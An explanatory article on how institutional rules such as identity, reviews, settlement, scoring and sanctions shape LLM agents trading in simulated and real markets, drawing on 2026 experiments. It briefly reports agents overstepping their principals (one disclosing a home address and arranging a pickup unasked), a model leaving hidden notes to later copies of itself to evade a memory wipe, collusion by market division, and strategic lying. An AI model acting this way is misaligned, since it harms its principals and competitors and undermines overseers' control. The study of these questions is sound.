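# How Market Rules Shape the Behaviour of LLM Agents: Scoring, Reviews, Settlement and Identity

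## What an agent economy is and which rules it needs

An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that takes actions such as bidding, buying or writing code to pursue a goal someone has set. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. In an agent economy, many LLM agents trade goods, services or work with one another. Their behaviour depends partly on their prompts, the text each agent receives about its role, its goal and how to conduct itself. It also depends on the rules of the market, such as who sees which offer, when money is transferred and what happens to a seller after a bad trade. Many of the rules in use today date from markets in which people did the trading.

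### Where agents trade in late 2026

In most agent trade so far, an agent buys from an ordinary shop. The most prominent example is Muse, a personal agent that Meta released in September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can browse, fill in forms, negotiate and pay, and it checks with its principal before buying. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a data page from the fraud-prevention company Forter, reports that agent orders on the company's merchant network between 26 and 30 November were 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. Muse placed 53% of the agent orders in the week to 29 November.

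This growth starts from a low base. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain in which AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic, and reports that only 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them. The rest have some reason for caution. Visa sent 22 agents shopping for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 trips each, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Muse can sell as well as buy, and *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) describes a case in which it gave a Facebook Marketplace buyer its principal's home address and arranged a pickup without the principal's knowledge.

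Trades with agents on both sides are rarer. The crypto exchange OKX opened a marketplace for them, OKX AI, in beta on 30 June 2026. Agents there post work, hire other agents and pay in stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar), according to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026). That launch-day report gives no trading volumes, so it is useful for describing the marketplace's rules but provides little evidence of how agents behave under them.

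The best real-world case of agents' market behaviour is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a one-week classifieds market for 69 of the company's employees. Claude, Anthropic's model, interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and Claude agents then did all the haggling without human sign-off. In the run that was honoured, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to swap the goods.

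*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that no existing system meets all four requirements for a full agent society: agents with their own objectives, shared rules, real autonomy, and a large population that keeps interacting over time. A week of trading among 69 colleagues probably fails the last requirement. Anyone who wants to see how a rule works among many agents over many rounds therefore mostly has to simulate the market.

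### One trade from start to finish

An agent that works for a small shop might post a job to write a program that reads suppliers' invoices into the shop's accounts. Other agents bid, and one wins and delivers the code. The shop's agent then pays and leaves a review. Before any of this can happen, whoever runs the platform has to make a series of choices.

One of them comes before anybody posts anything, and concerns identity: who may trade, and under what name. On OKX AI every agent has a single persistent identity, and its record from all its jobs accumulates there, however large the job and however the buyer paid. A platform could also let agents come and go under fresh names, which is easier for newcomers and for cheats. (The technical systems that prove which agent is which are a separate matter.)

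The next rule, matching, determines which agents see the job and when they may bid. In Project Deal the software looped through the agents at random and gave each a turn to post an item, make an offer or close a deal, so a fast agent had no edge, as it would have under first come, first served. But Lee and colleagues warn that a turn-taking protocol that works with a few agents may break down with many, once some of them learn to get in first by flooding the channel with messages.

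The shop's agent now has a dozen bids, ordered by a scoring rule, which turns outcomes into an agent's score, rank or survival in the market. If the platform ranks sellers by the number of jobs they win, a seller gains even from winning jobs it cannot do well. Ranking by jobs completed without complaint rewards caution, and perhaps talking buyers out of complaining.

Settlement is the step at which the shop pays, and its rule sets who bears the cost and when the money moves. On OKX AI, the platform holds the buyer's money in escrow until a condition is met for complex work, while the buyer pays instantly per call for standardised services. Payment protocols, the technical standards for transferring the money, do not specify which to use.

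Reviews come after payment and, together with complaints and payment histories, make up a seller's reputation, the record of past trades that others can see. The platform decides who may add to this record and who may read it. A review is only as reliable as the reviewer's judgement, which Project Deal gives some reason to worry about. In two of its four parallel runs, Anthropic gave some employees the strong model Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The employees with Haiku got measurably worse prices, yet participants rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 and of Opus's at 4.05, on a scale where 4 is the midpoint. Reviews based on these fairness judgements would not have revealed the worse prices.

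Finally, suppose the invoice program corrupts the shop's accounts a week later. The platform needs someone to decide whether the shop's complaint is true, and a sanction if it is, such as a refund, a lower rank or expulsion. OKX has a launch partner, GenLayer, for dispute resolution, according to The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact*. A platform that skips this step leaves the shop to bear the loss.

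### Rules and prompts

All of these are institutional rules, which are market rules that fix what agents may do, see, earn or lose. The platform applies these rules rather than the agents. Lee and colleagues define rules in nearly the same way, as covering permitted actions, visible information, the handling of conflicts and the consequences of violations.

A principal uses a prompt to ask an agent for certain conduct, while a platform uses a rule to change what an action yields or whether it is possible. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this difference fairly precise in a formal scheme for simulated economies. In its equations, the rules are a separate part of the economy's state. They affect how each agent updates its beliefs and picks an action, and how the market then turns all the agents' actions into prices and allocations. A last equation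 lets the rules themselves change before the next round. A prompt can work only through what the agent believes and chooses, but a rule also applies at the market step, so it still affects an agent that has misread or forgotten it.

In September 2026, Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, from shopping on its site (Bishop, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, 2026). While the block holds, Muse can't shop there, whatever its user writes in the prompt.

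In Anthropic's small Project Deal test, some employees told their agents to be nice and others told them to haggle hard. The hard hagglers' goods sold for about $6 more, but those employees had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and the effect was not statistically significant after Anthropic accounted for that. Aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less either. The choice of model mattered more. Opus as a seller got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item, and the median price in the market was $12.

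This result doesn't show that prompts have no effect. The sample was small, and the agents readily followed other instructions, including one that haggled throughout as a cowboy down on his luck. Anthropic also varied only the model between runs and kept the market's rules the same, so the data cannot show whether a rule would have worked better than a prompt.

Some controls fall between the two. Meta runs a second agent, the Sentinel, on the same machine as Muse, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without the Sentinel's approval. Because Meta separates the two agents at the system level, the Sentinel constrains Muse much as a rule would. But the Sentinel is part of one company's product, so a marketplace cannot count on every trader's agent having one.

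### The economics behind the choice of rules

The surplus of a trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. If the invoice program is worth $100 to the shop and careful work costs the seller $40, the surplus is $60. The price only determines how the two sides split it. At a price of $60, the shop gains $40 and the seller gains $20. Good rules let trades with a surplus happen and keep either side from taking from the other.

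A common obstacle is information asymmetry, where one side of a trade knows something relevant, such as quality, that the other does not. The classic account is George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"*, about used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). The argument also applies to code. Suppose sellers' costs are spread evenly between $0 and $100, better work costs more, and each job is worth one and a half times its cost to the buyer. Every possible trade then has a surplus, $25 on average. But buyers cannot see quality, so all work sells at one price.

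At a price of $60, only sellers with costs up to $60 accept. Their average cost is $30, and the average job is worth $45, so buyers won't pay $60. If the price falls to $45, the best sellers, whose costs are above $45, leave, and the average job is then worth about $34. The same thing happens at any price, because the average job on offer is always worth three quarters of what the buyer pays. The market shuts down, even though every job would have been worth more to the buyer than it cost the seller.

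Agents could ease this problem or make it worse. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, list used cars, insurance and legal services as markets that have it, and expect agents to help by checking many sources against each other. They also note that AI assistance can hide how much effort went into a proposal and make listings and reviews sound alike, which would leave buyers with less information to judge by.

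The hidden thing can also be what the seller does after winning the job. Suppose the seller can do careful work for $40 or sloppy work for $10, and sloppy code is worth only $20 to the shop. The price is again $60. The seller's expected profit then depends on the settlement rule:

| Settlement rule | Careful work | Sloppy work |
|---|---|---|
| Shop pays in advance | $20 | $50 |
| Shop pays only if the code passes tests (all careful work passes, 30% of sloppy work does) | $20 | $8 |

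An agent's best response is the action that earns it the most, given what the others do. When the shop pays in advance, the seller's best response is to do sloppy work. The shop can predict this, so its best response is not to hire, and the $60 of surplus is lost. Economists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium because neither side can gain by changing only its own action. Under the second rule, careful work pays the seller more, so hiring is worthwhile for the shop and the trade can go ahead.

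Choosing rules in this way is called mechanism design. The designer starts with the outcome they want, assumes that agents will act in their own interest, and looks for rules under which those actions produce that outcome. The method also shows when a rule will fail. In this example, sloppy work becomes more profitable again if more than half of it passes the tests. A prompt that tells the seller to be careful doesn't change any number in the table. It might still work if the agent puts following instructions ahead of profit, but the designer may not know whether it does.

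Shahidi and colleagues are optimistic about this kind of design because agents make it easier to find out what traders want, enforce commitments and verify identity. Mechanisms that were attractive only in theory may therefore become practical.

### Why rules made for people may not fit

In the week of 23 November, 80% of agent orders on Forter's network went through shops' ordinary web pages, up from 15% in early September. The rest used protocols built for agents. So agents increasingly encounter rules that shops wrote for human customers.

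One such rule has already failed in public. The RealReal, a secondhand luxury site, lets a shopper hold an item for 20 minutes by putting it in the cart. This is harmless when the shoppers are people, because hardly anyone will renew a hold all day. *Online Shopping Platforms Turn Against Third-Party AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) describes how reporters from The Verge had Muse agents renew holds repeatedly, which kept items away from other buyers for hours. The company responded by making it harder for agents to log in, fill a cart or check out. A limit on repeat holds might have been enough, and would have let agents go on buying. Job applications show the same weakness on a larger scale. Shahidi and colleagues note that applying now takes so little effort that many firms report several times as many applications as before. The effort of applying used to filter out some applications without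 a written rule.

A limit on holds works only if a principal cannot get around it by opening many accounts. A person who loses a good reputation loses something that took years to build, but an operator whose agent is banned can start a copy of the same model under a new name with almost no effort or expense, unless the identity rule prevents it.

Copies of one model are also likely to make the same error at the same time. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) explains that market prices stay sound despite agents' errors if the market is large and the errors are independent and average out to zero. Since one product places half of all agent orders on a network, independence seems a poor assumption.

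LLM agents also differ from human traders in what they remember. A fine deters a human trader because the trader remembers it. An LLM agent works from its context, the text it is currently processing, plus any memory its operator has added. If last month's penalty appears in neither, it cannot affect the agent's next bid, although the principal may notice the loss and change the agent. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that an agent could gain an advantage by choosing not to store something. They also mention a safety test in which Claude, expecting its memory to be wiped, tried to leave hidden notes for later instances of itself.

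Researchers don't yet know how well best responses predict what LLM agents do. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models choose much as textbook economic agents would, and bargain roughly as theory predicts, but also work that casts doubt on whether the models have stable preferences. They think the agents optimise something, but that nobody can be sure what. They add that even slight differences between agents and people can grow large once many agents respond to one another. Some differences have no human counterpart. For example, agents that can read each other's source code can sustain cooperation in a one-off game where textbook players would betray each other, and competing sellers could presumably use the same ability to keep prices high. A designer can reasonably draft a rule by working out the best responses to it, as in the table above, but then has to run agents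 with and without the rule to find out what it does.

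## How to measure the effect of a single rule

When a designer runs a simulated market with and without a rule, everything else should stay the same, including the models, the prompts, the task and each trader's values and costs. LLM agents rarely behave identically twice, so the designer has to run both versions several times and check whether the difference in results is larger than chance would produce.

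### The procedure

Suppose a designer wants to know whether escrow makes sellers of code more careful. They set up a job board with ten seller agents and a fixed list of jobs, and record how many jobs the sellers do carefully when buyers pay in advance. Then they start again with the same agents and jobs, but hold each payment until the code passes its tests. The jobs have to stay the same because better results on easier jobs would look like an effect of escrow. If the designer also adds a line about quality to the sellers' prompts, either change could explain an improvement.

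The prompts can't stay entirely the same, though. Agents have to know about the escrow to respond to it, so the prompts have to describe it, and the experiment then measures the rule together with its description. One check is to describe the same rule in two or three ways. If the results differ as much between descriptions as between rules, the experiment hasn't shown much about the rule.

The sample size is the number of separate runs, with no memory carried over between them. Ten sellers in one market are not ten independent observations, because they see the same prices and respond to one another. If one starts to underbid, the rest may follow.

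When there are only a few runs, shuffling their labels ("with escrow" and "without escrow") is a simple way to check whether luck could explain a difference. Suppose three runs with escrow produce 10, 12 and 15 careful jobs, and three runs without it produce 4, 6 and 7. If escrow made no difference, the labels would be arbitrary, and every way of dividing the six numbers into two groups of three would be equally likely. There are 20 such divisions, and only one puts the three highest numbers in the escrow group, so chance alone would produce a split this clear in escrow's favour one time in 20. With two runs of each version there are only six divisions, so a perfect split would occur by chance one time in six. Five runs of each version allow 252 divisions, which is enough to make a perfect split convincing.

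### A code market under different rules

*House Rules*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, applies this approach to agents that sell one another code. Its open-source testbed, Game of Agents, combines a code marketplace with a public chat channel and a poker tournament in which agents have skill ratings. Researchers can change the mix of agents and the rules for scoring, reviews, settlement and visible identities while keeping the task the same. The released data cover 39 runs, and the paper adds some matched control runs.

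The simplest results concern how many purchases the agents made in three hours. The prompt, which was a cooperative one, stayed the same in all three versions of the market:

| Public reviews | Settlement | Purchases in three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Buyer pays the seller | 12.2 |
| No | Buyer pays the seller | 2.5 |
| Yes | Purchase costs the buyer nothing | 32.0 |

Purchases fell to about a fifth of their former level without public reviews, and rose by a factor of 2.6 when buyers paid nothing. Ordinarily a sale is a net transfer, so the buyer loses what the seller gains. The paper calls the version in which buyers pay nothing "additive settlement", which presumably means the seller still earns the price but nobody's balance goes down.

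Both comparisons use the same baseline average of 12.2. If those baseline runs happened to be unusually busy, the effect of removing reviews would look too large and the effect of free purchases too small. How likely this is depends on how many runs are behind each average and how much they varied, and the paper's abstract reports neither. A fivefold drop is probably too large for luck alone to explain, but a designer shouldn't rely much on the exact ratios.

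The abstract also concludes that institutional design caused the largest changes in behaviour. The purchase figures can't show that rules matter more than prompts, because the prompt stayed the same. A different prompt might have changed purchases by just as much.

For the scoring rule, the paper compares the observed behaviour with chance. Under a placement-based rule, which scores agents by their finishing position, 19 of 291 agent-runs (presumably one agent's record in one run) showed what the paper calls extreme laddering. To estimate how often luck would produce this pattern, the researchers randomly reassigned each game's results among its players. This gave an expected count of about 0.76, so the real count was about 25 times as high. The abstract doesn't define extreme laddering, so the comparison is evidence of how unusual the pattern was but not of how much harm it did.

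Such a baseline is useful because people easily underestimate how many striking patterns luck produces. If six equally good agents play five games, the chance that a particular agent finishes in the top half every time is 1 in 32. Across 50 runs with six agents each, luck alone would produce about nine such streaks, so a designer who counted nine would be wrong to attribute them to the scoring rule.

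But shuffling removes differences in skill as well as any effect of the rule, and a strong player would also finish near the top repeatedly. The factor of 25 therefore makes luck a poor explanation for the laddering, but it doesn't show that placement-based scoring caused it. The same count under a different scoring rule would help test this, but the abstract doesn't report one. The 291 agent-runs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because agents in the same game affect each other's results and the 19 cases could cluster in a few runs.

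The paper's other findings are harder to quantify. When agents could see which model family the others belonged to, one agent asked others of its own family to coordinate, and none of them answered. This shows that visible identities can lead to such an attempt, but a single message isn't enough to estimate how often that would happen. The effects of equalising the agents' ratings depended on which agents were in the population, so a designer who tests that rule with one mix of agents can't assume the same result with another.

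### The same traders in five trading formats

In a code market, nobody knows exactly what a program is worth to its buyer, so it is hard to tell whether more purchases are an improvement. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, avoided this problem by assigning every trader a value or a cost. Four buyers valued one unit of a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50. Four sellers could supply one unit each at costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. To find the largest possible surplus, one can pair the highest value with the lowest cost and work down:

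| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 90 | 45 | 45 |
| 70 | 65 | 5 |
| 50 | 85 | −35 |

The first three trades produce a total gain of 120 and the fourth would lose 35, so the efficient outcome is three trades. Any single price between 65 and 70 leads to this outcome, because three buyers and three sellers want to trade at that price, while the buyer with a value of 50 and the seller with a cost of 85 stay out.

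The agents knew only their own value or cost and the public history of earlier periods. They all received the same instructions about payoffs. Chupilkin then varied the trading format:

- In a call market, all traders submit sealed bids and asks. The software matches the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on for as long as the bid covers the ask. Each pair trades at the midpoint.
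- In a continuous double auction, agents arrive one at a time in random order. Each can accept the best standing offer, post a new one or pass.
- In a posted-offer market, sellers post take-it-or-leave-it prices, and then all buyers choose a seller at the same moment.
- A posted-bid market is the reverse, with buyers posting prices and sellers choosing.
- In bilateral bargaining, the software pairs buyers and sellers at random. Both make one proposal, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

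Chupilkin ran ten independent markets of five periods each for every combination of format and model. The table gives the percentage of the 120 that the agents realised. Each model's average is the simple mean across the five formats.

| Trading format | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
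| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Posted-offer market | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Posted-bid market | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |
| Average | 72.7 | 81.0 | 56.9 | 68.8 | 69.8 |

In a call market, an agent only has to name a price it would accept, and the software matches buyers with sellers. In the posted-offer market, several buyers can choose the same cheap seller, and only one of them can trade. Agents completed an average of 1.52 trades per period there, compared with 2.55 in the call market.

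The format also affected how buyers and sellers split the realised surplus. The agents posted prices that favoured the other side, so buyers got 83.7% of the surplus when sellers posted the prices and only 14.3% when buyers did.

In bilateral bargaining, some of the loss comes from random pairing. If the buyer with a value of 50 trades with the seller with a cost of 30, they gain a surplus of 20, but the buyer with a value of 100 can no longer trade with the cheapest seller. Averaged over all possible pairings, agents who completed every trade that produced a surplus would realise about 101 of the 120, or 84%. The actual average was 56%, so random pairing accounts for about 16 points of the loss, and the other 28 come from pairs that could have gained from a trade but whose proposals didn't meet. Gemini reached 81%, close to the 84% that random pairing allows on average.

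In this market, the choice of format mattered somewhat more than the choice of model. The format averages in the table run from 56.4 to 88.6, a spread of about 32 points, while the model averages run from 56.9 to 81.0, a spread of about 24. The comparison is rough because both spreads depend on which formats and models Chupilkin included, and the spread among five formats tends to be slightly wider than the spread among four models.

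The combination of format and model mattered at least as much as either alone. If their effects were separate and added up, Gemini would have realised about 71% in the continuous double auction, because the format is slightly better than average and Gemini slightly worse. It realised 35%. In bilateral bargaining, Gemini would have realised 55% on the same assumption, but it realised 81%. In a standard decomposition of the variance among the 20 figures, the format accounts for about 32%, the model for 22% and particular combinations for the remaining 46%, although that last share includes some random variation. A designer therefore needs to know which models will be trading to work out which format is best.

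None of this is evidence that rules do more than prompts, because Chupilkin compared rules with models and never varied the agents' instructions on conduct. Other experiments do vary instructions. For example, *Institutional AI* (2026) compares enforced rules with a written ban on collusion, and in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

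The numbers also may not carry over to a real platform. The models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. The software lowered any bid above the buyer's value and raised any ask below the seller's cost, which a real platform couldn't do because it doesn't know traders' values or costs. The software also counted any answer without a recoverable valid action as a pass, so a low score may partly reflect bad formatting. Finally, the experiment used only one set of values and costs, so some results may be specific to that set. For example, the third trade is worth only 5, so a market that never completes it can still reach 96% efficiency.

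### Rules that reward honesty

Economists call a rule strategy-proof if telling the truth is a best response for each trader, whatever the others do. Such rules appeal to designers because traders have no reason to try to outwit the system, and because the platform learns what traders want. People often lie under these rules anyway, apparently because they don't understand or don't trust them.

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino tested LLM agents in markets without prices. In one version, five agents act as job seekers. Each ranks five companies, and a procedure then assigns one company to each agent. An agent tells the truth if it submits the ranking that the researchers gave it. For every procedure, they ran 100 trials of each of 30 set-ups, which combined two models (GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), three descriptions of the market and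 five sets of preferences. They registered their hypotheses and main analysis in advance, so they couldn't pick out only the comparisons that looked good.

The simplest strategy-proof procedure is random serial dictatorship. The software draws a random order, and each agent in turn gets the remaining company it ranked highest. Lying can hurt an agent but never help it, and the agents told the truth 99–100% of the time. People in experiments did so 40–60% of the time, although the instructions differed.

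Under deferred acceptance, a company holds on to its best applicant so far but can switch if a better one applies. A job seeker therefore loses nothing by trying for their favourite first. The agents received the instructions from an earlier experiment with people, which makes the comparison fairer. In the two sets of preferences used for this comparison, agents told the truth about 95% of the time and people about 55%.

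The Boston mechanism, named after the city's former system for assigning school places, is not strategy-proof. Each acceptance is immediately final, so a job seeker rejected by a popular company may find that their second choice has already gone. They can therefore do better by ranking a safer company first. The agents lied much more often under this mechanism, and those who lied often got a company they preferred to the one they would have got if everyone had been honest. The agents knew everyone's full preferences, which made it as easy as possible to work out when lying would help.

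So far the agents have behaved largely as the theory predicts, and more so than people do. Top trading cycles, which in effect lets applicants swap their priority at different companies, is an exception. It is also strategy-proof, yet Gemini's truth-telling rate was mostly between 70% and 90%. Gemini was generally more honest under a modified version of deferred acceptance, in which lying can sometimes help, while GPT-5.2 was generally more honest under top trading cycles. The researchers suggest that agents may misunderstand complicated procedures or reason themselves into a pointless lie, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

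The high rates of honesty are also harder to interpret because some agents named the mechanism and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompts mentioned neither. They may have recalled the answer from a textbook instead of working it out from the rule. Such recall helps a platform that adopts a well-known procedure, but it is less reassuring for one that invents its own, even if honesty is provably the best response. Hoshino and colleagues suggest publishing explanations of a new procedure so that future models might learn it.

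The study also gave agents formally identical markets under different names. They were about four percentage points less truthful when the market was for jobs than when it was for places in schools or nurseries. If a rule changes truthfulness by only four points, the wording used to describe it could therefore account for the whole effect.

### Results that mislead

A market with a new rule has to be compared with separate runs that lack the rule, not with the same market before the change, because results can shift a lot between rounds even when the rules stay the same. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) ran a continuous double auction ten times with each of three models, with five rounds per run and no rule changes. With GPT-5.4, the share of surplus realised rose from 36% in the fourth round to 67% in the fifth, even when averaged over the ten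 runs. A designer who had introduced a new rule between those two rounds would have seen efficiency almost double and might well have credited the rule.

Testing on a single model is also risky, particularly a small one chosen to save money. In the same experiment, GPT-5.4 mini reached 91% efficiency by the fifth round, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 72%. Struski and colleagues didn't design the study to measure the effect of model size, so these results don't show that small models generally trade better. But a platform that tested its auction only with GPT-5.4 mini would have overestimated how efficiently the larger models would trade there.

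A new rule can even help with one model and hurt with another. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, varied only what agents knew about each other's valuations, and repeated the experiment with ten current models. In one of their markets, two agents swap quantities of two resources. Under one rule, each agent sees only which resource the other prefers. Under the other, it sees exactly how much each resource is worth to the other. The researchers ran both rules on the same 90 markets. The table shows the gains that the agents realised, as a percentage of the maximum:

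| Model | Agents see preferences only | Agents see exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2 | 88.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 79.0 |

A designer would keep the exact values hidden after testing only GPT-6 Sol, but reveal them after testing only Claude Sonnet 5. The two models that lost from the extra information were already close to the maximum, so it could improve their results only slightly, but it could still help an agent push for a larger share. Erdogan and colleagues found that GPT-6 Sol's losses coincided with more counteroffers that raised the proposer's gain but reduced the total. Both agents in each of these markets ran on the same model, which will often not be true on an open platform.

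The measured effect of a rule also depends on the other rules. Erdogan and colleagues also ran a format almost the same as Chupilkin's call market, with sealed bids, sorting and midpoint prices, though they call it a double auction. When agents knew only the order of the traders' values and costs, Claude Opus 5.5 realised 94.6% of the possible gains and Grok 4.7 realised 97.4%. When they knew the exact figures, these shares fell to 64.1% and 62.1%. The likely reason is that agents who know the other side's figures hold out for a better price. With Chupilkin's numbers, a seller with a cost of 30 who knows that the buyer would pay 100 may ask for 90, while the buyer, who knows the seller's cost, may bid 40. They then miss a trade worth 70. The good results of call markets in Chupilkin's experiment may therefore depend on values being private.

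Finally, the rule may change what the measure means. When *House Rules* made purchases free to the buyer, the number of purchases rose from 12.2 to 32.0, but a buyer who pays nothing has little reason to turn down a barely useful program. Some of the extra purchases may still have been worthwhile, since copying code costs almost nothing and a price can keep away buyers who would have gained from it. We can't tell these cases apart from the number of purchases alone. That number would also be a poor target for a platform that earns a fee per sale, because the platform could raise it by subsidising purchases nobody needs.

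Trade volume can be misleading even without a subsidy, and so can prices. In Chupilkin's experiment, bilateral bargaining produced more trades per period than the posted-offer market (1.91 against 1.52) but realised the smallest share of the surplus of any format (56.4%, against 66.5% for the posted-offer market). Its prices were still the closest of any format to the efficient range of 65 to 70, because the price measure covers only the trades that took place.

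In a simulation, the designer can avoid this by assigning values and costs and measuring the surplus directly. Recording failed offers also helps. Erdogan and colleagues give separate scores to the best deal the agents proposed and the deal they reached, which shows whether a rule stops agents from finding good trades or from agreeing on them. For goods like code, whose value nobody can assign in advance, a designer could check whether buyers used what they bought and whether it improved their results.

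## When to rely on a rule and when on an instruction

The comparisons in *House Rules* and Chupilkin's experiment kept the agents' instructions on conduct the same. Two studies from 2026 examine both rules and instructions, and their results seem at first to contradict each other. In one, where firms choose how much to produce, fines reduced collusion (competitors coordinating to raise their profits at buyers' expense), while a written ban made hardly any difference. In the other, where agents sell expert services, a sentence about fairness nearly ended the most harmful kind of fraud, while two of the three market rules did little against it.

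### Fines and a written ban among competing producers

The evidence for fines comes from *Institutional AI*, which simulates Cournot competition, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as their total output rises. Two LLM agents each run a firm that can make up to 100 units per round, split however it likes between two products. In the 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues that the study replicates, each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the product that costs less to make is different for each firm. The price of each product is $100 minus 50 cents for every unit of it that the two firms sell.

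From these numbers one can work out what happens if each firm makes the most profitable response to the other's output (the Nash equilibrium), and what happens if each firm leaves its expensive product to the other and acts as a monopolist in its cheap one:

| | Nash equilibrium | Market division |
|---|---|---|
| Units of the cheap product per firm | 47 | 60 |
| Units of the expensive product per firm | 27 | 0 |
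| Price | $63 | $70 |
| Profit per firm and round | $1,444 | $1,800 |

When the firms divide the market, each earns an extra $356 a round, and buyers pay about $7 more per unit. The firms don't need to exchange messages to do this, because each can tell from the market history whether the other has stayed out of its product's market.

All the agents aimed to maximise long-run profit and kept notes between rounds. The researchers compared three regimes. With no governance, the prompt didn't mention collusion. With a written ban, it included a notice prohibiting coordination, market division and deliberate limits on output, but violations had no consequences. With sanctions, software checked every round for warning signs, such as one firm making most of a product. A flagged firm first received a warning. If the signs persisted, it lost 35%, then 75%, then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum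 fine of $200. As a last resort, it was suspended and couldn't produce anything. Firms could regain their good standing after a few clean rounds.

The researchers also give a condition under which collusion doesn't pay. Let Δπ be the extra profit per round from colluding, p the probability that the evidence triggers a sanction, and S the expected loss from that sanction. Firms then have no reason to collude if

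pS ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is $356. If the monitor catches market division half of the time, the sanction has to be at least $712. The lowest fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630, which isn't quite enough, but the next fine, $1,350, is. Better monitoring can replace higher fines, so the lowest fine would be enough if the monitor caught division at least 57% of the time.

The condition is too lenient when sanctions come late. In this study, the first sanction took effect in about the fifth round on average, and the first step on the ladder is only a warning. A firm that divides the market for four rounds before any sanction gains about $1,420, so a single fine of $1,350 would still leave it better off than if it had competed throughout. A designer should therefore compare the sanction with the firm's total gain up to the time the sanction takes effect.

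Each regime had 90 runs, spread evenly over six pairings of models (three models paired with themselves, and three mixed pairs). The researchers gave every run a collusion tier from 0 to 4, where 4 means severe collusion. The tier was based on how far concentration (how much of a product a single firm makes) and specialisation (how much of its output a firm puts into one product) exceeded their levels in the Nash equilibrium.

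| | No governance | Written ban | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier, all 90 runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean tier, Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Mean tier, GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Mean tier, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |

Sanctions lowered the mean tier in all six pairings, which would happen by chance only one time in 64 if they had no effect. The ban had almost no effect on average, but collusion fell with Grok and rose with GPT-5 Mini. With only 15 runs per pairing, some of these changes may be due to chance.

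The threat of sanctions alone wasn't enough to deter the firms. Over the 90 runs, the software issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, nearly five per run, and suspended firms 12 times. Firms that had worked out the condition above would have avoided most of these sanctions. It seems more likely that the agents adjusted only after paying fines, and sometimes not even then, since almost a quarter of the runs still showed strong or severe collusion.

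*Learning to Behave* (Bojja and E, 2026) also found that stated norms did little without enforcement. The study tested two Gemini-2.5 agents under five regimes in a Stackelberg duopoly, a market in which one firm moves first and the other responds. Norms alone were cheap talk, the economists' term for statements that have no direct consequences and bind nobody. Norms combined with occasional, explained enforcement produced "directional" improvements, which usually means the results were in the right direction without being statistically convincing. But with no governance at all, the agents engaged in predation (roughly, trying to drive the rival out) only about 13% of the time, so norms and enforcement had little room to help.

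### Rules and objectives in a market for expert services

A car owner often can't tell what repair a rattling engine needs, or judge afterwards whether the mechanic did the right one. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated a market of this kind with GPT-5.1 agents. Four experts compete for four consumers, each of whom is equally likely to have a big or a small problem. Only the experts can tell which. A big treatment costs the expert 6 and solves both kinds of problem, while a small treatment costs 2 and solves only small problems. A solved problem is worth 10 to the consumer. The experts post a price for each treatment, and each consumer then picks an expert or stays out of the market and receives 1.6.

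An expert can cheat in three ways:

- Undertreatment is giving the small treatment for a big problem, which leaves the problem unsolved.
- Overtreatment is giving the big treatment for a small problem.
- Overcharging is giving the small treatment and charging for the big one.

Undertreatment does the most damage, because the consumer loses 10 so that the expert can save 4. Overtreatment wastes 4. Overcharging only moves money from the consumer to the expert, unless it scares consumers away.

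Erlei and Meub tested two rules against these frauds. Under verifiability, the consumer can see which treatment the expert provided, so the expert has to charge the price of that treatment and can't overcharge. Under liability, the expert has to solve the problem and can't undertreat. They also varied the objective in the experts' prompts. Some experts had no stated objective, and others were told to maximise their own payoff, care only about fairness between themselves and the consumer, or maximise the total payoff of both.

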